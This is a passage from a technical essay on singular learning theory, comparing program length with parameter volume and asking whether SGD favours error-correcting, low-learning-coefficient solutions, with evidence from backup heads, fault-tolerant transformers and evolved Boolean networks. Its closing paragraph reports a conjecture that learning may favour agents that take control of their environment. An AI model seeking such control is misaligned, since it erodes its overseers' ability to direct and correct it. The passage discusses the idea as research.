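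Furman argues against speaking only of functions because a learner never has access to the shortest program for a function. Gradient descent responds to the current implementation and to nearby settings of the weights. Two networks that compute the same function can have different neighbourhoods in weight space, and so react differently to the next batch of data. One reader objected that generalisation depends on the function alone, since a table and a trigonometric rule that agree everywhere make the same predictions. Furman agreed that the final claim is about the learned function; the implementation helps explain how training reaches that function.

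Nobody has defined an effective program, which is the weak point of this account. Weights vary continuously, so one can gradually change a network that has a certain subroutine into one that lacks it, with no clear point at which the program changes. Furman hopes that the geometry of degenerate parameters will provide a definition. Until it does, "training finds simple effective programs" is less precise than either Skalse's claim about $P(f)$ or Murfet's about $\lambda$. Furman also expects gradient training to depart from the Bayesian picture in some cases. For example, a network can store a pseudorandom function in its weights, so that function has some prior probability, but he doubts that gradient descent would ever find it.

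### Can length and volume be made to agree?

On one kind of machine, length and volume coincide. Suppose a universal machine reads programs of exactly 1,000 bits, all equally probable, and 100 bits are enough to compute some function. The remaining 900 bits can then take any values, so at least $2^{900}$ of the $2^{1000}$ programs compute the function, a share of at least $2^{-100}$. Short programs get more weight here because they leave more of the input unused, as they do in Murfet and Troiani's model.

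Bushnaq proposed extending this to neural networks. In a February 2025 post, he sketched a proof that Bayesian learning with a uniform prior over weights is equivalent to Solomonoff's method restricted to programs with limited length, running time and memory. The proof concerns recurrent networks and transformers that feed each output back in as input, because these can repeat a step without new weights. Some weights would simulate a universal machine and the rest would store its program. For networks without such a loop, he expected $\lambda$ to correspond to circuit size instead.

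Murfet objected that program length does not automatically appear in the error bound. When the hypotheses form a list, it appears only if someone chooses the prior weights to reflect it. When the parameters are continuous, the leading term is $\lambda\log n$ and the prior affects only the terms that do not grow with $n$. Bushnaq replied that no one has to put program length into the prior, since the architecture does it. Each bit of program that a network does not need leaves some of its weights free to vary.

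In the same discussion, he gave a bound from his construction at that time. For weights stored with $b$ bits each, a transformer whose internal vectors have $r$ entries, and data from a program $\mu$, the total excess loss in bits is at most

$$b\left[N_U + \frac{9 + 5r}{2}\,C(\mu)\right] + \text{constant},$$

where $N_U$ is the number of weights needed to simulate the machine. With $b = 16$ and $r = 512$, each bit of the program adds about 20,600 bits to the bound, compared with one bit in Solomonoff's own result. Bushnaq called this way of storing programs stupidly inefficient and hoped to reduce the factor, but he had not published a proof.

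Even a perfect version of this bound would limit $\lambda$ only from above. A network can always run the shortest program on its simulated machine, so $\lambda$ is at most a constant plus a multiple of that program's length. But the network may also have an implementation with a lower $\lambda$ that doesn't use the simulation. Murfet pointed out that error correction is one way to lower $\lambda$ below the number of bits in use, and Bushnaq agreed that $\lambda$ can be smaller than his limit.

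A later post by Bushnaq, *From SLT to AIT* (2025), proves a more general and less specific result. Take any model that maps parameters to probabilities for a yes-or-no label, with a uniform prior over a bounded region. Choose any parameter $w^*$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$, and let $V_{\sup}(w^*, \varepsilon)$ be the fraction of the region where the log probabilities (in bits) are within $\varepsilon$ of those at $w^*$ on *every* possible input. Each parameter in that fraction gives $n$ observed labels at least $2^{-n\varepsilon}$ times the probability that $w^*$ gives them. Keeping only this part of the integral for $Z_n$ yields

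$$-\log_2 Z_n \le \sum_{i=1}^n -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i, w^*) + n\varepsilon + \log_2\frac{1}{V_{\sup}(w^*, \varepsilon)}.$$

If the fraction is $2^{-5000}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, then over 100,000 labels the learner loses at most 5,100 bits more than $w^*$, or 0.051 bits per label.

The bound contains no unknown constants and holds at every sample size. It also does not require independent inputs, so it still applies if the inputs change after training. The drawback is that $V_{\sup}$ can be much smaller than the volume that defines $\lambda$. Suppose a network learns to recognise animals from outdoor photographs, and one weight affects only its output on indoor photographs. The training data do not constrain that weight, so it adds nothing to $\lambda$. But the weight must be set correctly for the network to work indoors, so it adds to the new bound.

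Like Watanabe's theorems, this result applies to polynomials as much as to neural networks. To connect it with program length, one would have to show that some architecture can simulate a bounded universal machine with only a fixed overhead. Bushnaq tried and failed to prove this for transformers that write out intermediate steps, and said he had not tried for recurrent networks. The difficulty is the unused weights. A very negative bias can switch off a spare neuron, but its other weights can then vary only while they remain too small to switch it on again. Unlike unused bits on the universal machine, which are completely free, these weights are only partly free, so factors such as $(9 + 5r)/2$ keep appearing in front of the program length.

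### Why the preference should suit the data

Whether a learner's preference helps it generalise depends on the tasks. In the Boolean experiment, if we average over all $2^{128}$ possible targets, every learner gets half of the 64 test labels wrong, including the one that starts from $\sigma_w = 1$. That learner does better in practice only if simple targets come up more often than complex ones.

Skalse explicitly assumes that real problems follow something like Solomonoff's prior, so that functions with short descriptions are more likely to generate data, and he says that mathematics cannot establish this. Furman's account likewise requires both that networks favour simple programs and that real tasks have simple solutions. Mingard and colleagues instead infer that the natural world must also be biased towards simplicity to some extent, because networks with this bias succeed on so many scientific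 problems. That is a reasonable inference, but because it uses the success of networks as evidence about the world, it cannot also independently explain that success.

Solomonoff's error bound holds for every computable sequence, and defenders of his method sometimes argue from this that it needs no such assumption. But the bound allows as many errors as the right program has bits, so it is only useful when that program is short. The learning coefficient has the same limitation. If representing the truth in a given architecture takes a $\lambda$ of 100,000, then at 10,000 examples the term $\lambda/n$ is 10 nats, whereas guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 nats. The asymptotic formula is far from accurate there, and the theory does not guarantee that such a network will predict well.

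## Do trained networks favour solutions that correct errors?

The voting program corrects errors, which gives it a lower learning coefficient than the shorter program, so a Bayesian learner with enough data prefers it. But engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), not by sampling from a posterior. The probability that SGD ends near a given setting of the weights is a sum over all the paths that lead there, and Murfet has noted that the free energy formula has no counterpart for this probability. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) also cautions that the weights SGD finds are not necessarily the most probable under the posterior.

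*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that SGD and many other optimisers can be derived as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. This connects SGD to Bayesian updating, but it doesn't establish whether SGD favours low $\lambda$ among equally accurate solutions.

There is a partial link when we add random noise to every step. Take a linear neuron with one incoming weight $a$ and two outgoing weights $b_1$ and $b_2$, and suppose that it should contribute nothing, so that $K = a^2(b_1^2 + b_2^2)$. If both outgoing weights are zero, $a$ is free and $\lambda = 1$. If $a$ is zero, both outgoing weights are free and $\lambda = 1/2$. Now start with the outgoing weights at zero and add noise at a temperature $T$, so that in the long run the weights visit each point in proportion to $e^{-K/T}$. For a given $a$, each outgoing weight fluctuates around zero with variance $T/(2a^2)$. The average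 slope in the direction of $a$ is then

$$\left\langle \frac{\partial K}{\partial a} \right\rangle = 2a\,\langle b_1^2 + b_2^2\rangle = \frac{2T}{a}.$$

The noise therefore pulls $a$ towards zero, where $\lambda$ is lower, and the pull is ten times as strong at $a = 0.1$ as at $a = 1$. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) describes how, for analytic losses in general, noisy gradient descent similarly drifts towards more singular regions, with a pull that grows without limit near them. Networks with non-analytic activations, such as ReLUs, would need a separate theory.

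The randomness in ordinary SGD comes from the choice of examples in each batch, not from added noise of this kind. With squared error, a network that fits every example exactly has zero gradient on every batch, so SGD stops changing its weights. The bias towards low $\lambda$ can therefore disappear among perfect solutions, which is where Murfet's comparison of equally accurate programs applies.

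### Comparing SGD with the posterior

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, trained many identical small networks with SGD to separate two interleaved crescents of points. They approximated the posterior with SGLD, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared how often each method reached each cluster. The SGD solutions were concentrated at low values of the LLC, as a Bayesian account would predict. But SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did, and the two distributions agreed only after a correction for how easily SGD can reach each region. The correction contains an adjustable length scale, and they chose the value that best matched the observed SGD solutions, so some of the final agreement (a divergence of 0.009) comes from the fit.

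Their theory also assumes that SGD has nearly settled into a steady state. For the image classifier ResNet18, they found that the distance the weights travelled after $t$ steps grew like $t^{0.004}$. At that rate, a thousand times as many steps would increase the distance by about 3 per cent. Weights that move so slowly cannot explore distant regions in any realistic time, even if those regions have high posterior probability.

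Another way to test SGD is to replace it with guessing, which means drawing random sets of weights until some sets fit the training data. If guessing generalises as well as SGD, the volume of good solutions is enough to explain generalisation, and the training method hardly matters. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) reports such a test on pairs of image classes, with 100 fitting networks for each method and training-set size. Wider networks generalised better when trained by SGD, but not when their weights were guessed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved a similar result for matrix factorisation, where the "network" is a product of matrices. They showed that guessing generalises worse as the matrices get wider, becoming worse than gradient descent, but better as the number of matrices grows.

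Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of data explains why such experiments disagree. Guessing is feasible only with very small training sets, of up to 32 examples in the earlier experiments, while the experiments that favoured volume used much larger ones. To study sizes in between, they used networks whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$, with 30, 300 or 600 training images of digits or clothing. They took a random walk through the weights, keeping a running count for every combination of training and test accuracy and avoiding combinations that already had high counts. This let them reach the very rare networks that fit every training image and estimate how many there are at each level of test accuracy. Across three architectures, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

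This supports the view that SGD becomes more like posterior sampling with more data, though 600 images is still a small training set. We can learn little about $\lambda$ from it, because weights that take only two values have no volume law and so no learning coefficient. Pakman and colleagues count networks by accuracy, as the Oxford group counted Boolean functions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) also notes that a trained network may be in a small region if many similar regions together have a large volume. We therefore can't infer from the LLC of one trained network whether volume determined where SGD ended.

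### Robustness without a preference for low λ

If researchers do find error correction in a trained network, it may be there only because errors occurred during training. In the earlier pair of solutions, with $K = w^2$ and $K = w^4$, the quartic solution's lower $\lambda$ gives it an advantage of 2.3 nats at 10,000 examples.

Now add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to $w$ every time the network runs, during training as well. The average losses at $w = 0$ become

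$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 0.01, \qquad \mathbb{E}[w^4] = 3 \times 0.1^4 = 0.0003.$$

Over 10,000 examples, the quartic solution's loss is 97 nats lower, so any method that minimises the loss, Bayesian or not, will now favour it. When the computation is noisy, robust solutions are more accurate, and the resulting preference for them can be far stronger than the one that comes from $\lambda$. Evidence for Murfet's mechanism therefore has to come from networks that became robust to errors in their weights without being exposed to such errors in training.

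### Backup heads in language models

In 2024 Murfet named "backup heads" in transformers as a good candidate for learned error correction. Heads are units that work in parallel within an attention layer. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", some heads copy "Mary" to the output. If researchers disable those heads, later heads that had been mostly inactive on this task begin to copy the name.

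In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured such compensation on ordinary text. A language model gives each possible next token a score, or logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities. Rushing and Nanda calculated how much each head adds directly to the correct token's score. Then they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how far the score fell. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2 after the replacement, the rest of the network has made up 0.3.

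Many heads in Pythia-1B showed this effect when tested on a million tokens, and it also appeared in other model families and sizes. It was strongest in later layers. The repair was partial on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it more than made up for the missing head, so removing the head improved the prediction.

A good part of this has a mundane cause. Before producing scores, the network divides its accumulated output by a measure of its size, an operation called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the accumulated output smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, and the head's direct contribution changes by $\Delta$, the score changes by

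$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\times\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta.$$

If the score is 15, $\Delta = -0.5$ and the ratio is 1.02, the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that LayerNorm compensates for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers.

In another mechanism, neurons partly cancel what earlier heads have written. If a head adds 0.5 to a score and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.35, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.15. Attention heads can do this too. *Copy Suppression* (2023) finds that some heads lower the scores of names that earlier heads have copied, and that the suppressing heads compensate by a different mechanism from the backup heads.

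Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, would directly favour networks with backups. It cannot be the whole explanation, because in 2023 McGrath and colleagues found the same phenomenon, which they called the "Hydra effect", in models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, that each layer adjusts a provisional output to reduce the remaining error. A later head would then do a job whenever an earlier head had not done it. Some heads do contribute less when researchers feed the heads' own output back into them. But the heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated patterns do not seem to have backups.

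Even genuine partial repair need not lower $\lambda$. Suppose an error $e$ in a head's output changes the final scores in proportion to $e$, and later layers always remove 70 per cent of that change. The divergence then falls from $ce^2$ to $0.09\,ce^2$, which is still quadratic in $e$. The repair widens the range of acceptable errors by a factor of 3.3 and saves 1.2 nats, but the saving does not grow with $n$. $\lambda$ falls only if later layers cancel small errors completely at leading order, as the majority vote does. Rushing and Nanda's experiments replace a head's whole output, so they do not show how small errors in the weights affect the loss.

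Recovery from corrupted text is less closely related to $\lambda$, because the errors are in the input and the weights stay fixed. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) tests whether this recovery depends on particular attention heads by making 4, 6 or all 8 heads in a layer attend equally to every earlier position. Text from the web contains spelling mistakes and missing words, so a network can learn to handle them just by reducing its training loss.

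### Are ordinary networks stable under noise?

In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and co-authors linked noise stability to generalisation. When they injected Gaussian noise into one layer of a trained image classifier, later layers damped it. Later layers also damp the errors that compression introduces, so a network with this property is easy to compress. Arora's team used this to prove a generalisation bound for the compressed network. However, damping by a constant factor, like partial repair, makes the loss less steep without changing the exponent.

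Recent experiments with language models make ordinary training look much less favourable to robustness. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of transformers with up to about a billion weights and simulated running them on chips that save energy by tolerating faults. Each time a model ran on such a chip, every block of four entries in its main matrix products had probability $p$ of dropping out. Some models were trained with these faults, while others were exposed to them only after training.

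The models trained without faults were fragile. Above a certain fault rate, more training data could make them worse. Faults spread their predictions over too many tokens, which rescaling the scores could correct, but also scrambled the scores in ways that no rescaling can undo. McCourt and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that ordinary language models depend on a few unusually large weights, whose number grows during training. The models trained with faults lost almost none of their capacity until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training.

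Robustness appeared where the training loss rewarded it, and up to roughly the level of noise included in training. If gradient training strongly favoured error correction even when the loss didn't reward it, we would expect the first group to show more of it. This suggests that SGD doesn't produce robust computation by default. The experiment doesn't rule out a weaker preference for low $\lambda$, because dropping a block is a large change, whereas $\lambda$ depends on the effect of very small ones.

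The results of McCourt and colleagues also suggest that large networks can learn efficient error correction when trained with faults. They asked how large a fault-free model would have to be to match each fault-trained one. If a model with a billion weights performs like a fault-free one with 600 million, its useful fraction is 0.6. Simple repetition would make this fraction fall towards zero as models grow, because more parts can fail and each needs more copies. An efficient error-correcting code would keep it above some fixed level. In the experiments, the fraction first fell with size and then rose again. This evidence is indirect, because they inferred the codes from performance curves and did not identify one inside a network. They conjecture that the fraction stays above zero at any size.

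### Error-correcting codes that evolve

To explain why learning might find such codes, McCourt and colleagues point to their earlier experiments on evolution. In *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (2023, published in PRX Life in 2026), McCourt, Fiete and Chuang used Boolean networks, which are small sets of on-off nodes that each update from a few others according to a table. In one task, a network of eight nodes received two input bits and had to output 1 only if both were 1. Noise flipped each node with a probability of about 1 per cent at every step except the last. The networks had to hold the answer until a time that varied at random, so reaching it briefly was not enough.

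Evolution started from random networks, changed their tables and connections, and kept the variants with the fewest wrong answers. Across 150 populations, more than 80 per cent of the evolved networks made errors less often than a single node, and the median network reduced the error rate almost tenfold. The nodes typically settled into one pattern for "yes" and a nearly or exactly opposite pattern for "no", and returned to whichever pattern they had settled into within a step or two after a disturbance. The search examined only about $10^8$ of roughly $10^{40}$ possible networks.

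The codes also protected the networks against mutations, which are permanent changes to the tables or connections. An error-correcting network survived three successive mutations to its tables about as often as a network without error correction survived one. It could therefore accumulate changes that would have made other networks fail, and so reach further improvements.

This second finding is close to the idea behind $\lambda$. A mutation changes the program itself, and a network that survives many mutations has many working neighbours. A search that moves at random among working networks will tend to spend more time where they are more common, whether or not noise disturbs the computation. But McCourt and colleagues argue that noise is necessary to start the process, because without it there is no pressure to develop a first, small code. Robustness to mutations is then a by-product that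 helps evolution continue. The result supports a preference for error correction in noisy systems, but gives no reason to expect one from a search over noise-free networks.

### Interference between computations

A neural network may have a source of errors even on perfect hardware. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. One reader of Murfet's 2024 post proposed that large networks run many short programs in superposition, and that each program must keep correcting interference from the others.

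Correction would be necessary because interference between features can build up across layers. In a layer of 1,000 neurons where features have random directions, two directions typically overlap by about 0.03. If ten other features are active with strength 1, their combined interference with an absent feature has a standard deviation of 0.1. A neuron that responds only to signals above 0.5 will then register the absent feature as present about three times in ten million. If interference instead built up through ten layers, with each layer adding independent interference of the same size, the standard deviation would reach 0.32 and the error rate would rise to about 6 per cent.

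So if a network computes in superposition, gradient descent should strongly favour learning the cut-offs because they reduce the loss, even without a preference for a low learning coefficient $\lambda$. A cut-off might also absorb small errors in the weights, which would lower $\lambda$, but it need not. In the hexagon solution of the toy model described earlier, every direction that affects the loss still adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, so handling interference did not lower $\lambda$ there.

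### Agents that need less precision

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect rewards, so the relevant loss is its *regret*, which is how far its expected reward falls below the best achievable. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free energy formula to this setting by replacing the training loss with the regret estimated from $n$ episodes. Here $\lambda$ describes how quickly regret rises around a policy. The proof covers the best policies when no episode can earn more than the optimal average from its starting point. This condition holds, for example, when each action has a fixed result and the model contains an optimal policy. The proof applies to a generalised posterior, and its relation to gradient training remains open.

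In the accompanying experiment, a network learned to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main example, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random place in the rest. The network first learned to move the mouse up or left at random, then to take it to the top-left region, through the cheese if possible, and finally to take it straight to the cheese. At each transition the regret fell sharply and the estimated LLC rose. The free energy formula predicts this order, although other accounts of learning also predict that simple behaviour comes before complicated behaviour.

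A less prominent result bears more directly on whether gradient training favours low $\lambda$. During the final stage, the estimated LLC gradually fell in every run while the policy hardly changed. Training seems to have moved towards less precise implementations of nearly the same behaviour, even though no noise was deliberately added to the weights. A simpler possibility is that the preferred action's score pulls further ahead of the others as training continues. If its lead is $g$, the probability of another action is about $e^{-g}$, so increasing the lead from 5 to 10 makes the policy about 150 times less sensitive to small changes in the scores. This would lower the estimated LLC without any error correction.

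Murfet has also conjectured that agents able to control their environment may need less precise policies. For instance, a robot that first builds a fence around its work area can then steer less carefully. If learning favours policies that tolerate imprecision, it might therefore favour taking control. The mouse example cannot test this, because the mouse cannot move the walls or the cheese. The conjecture also depends on how precisely the agent must act to gain control, just as the voting program has the lower $\lambda$ only if its extra instructions are few enough.
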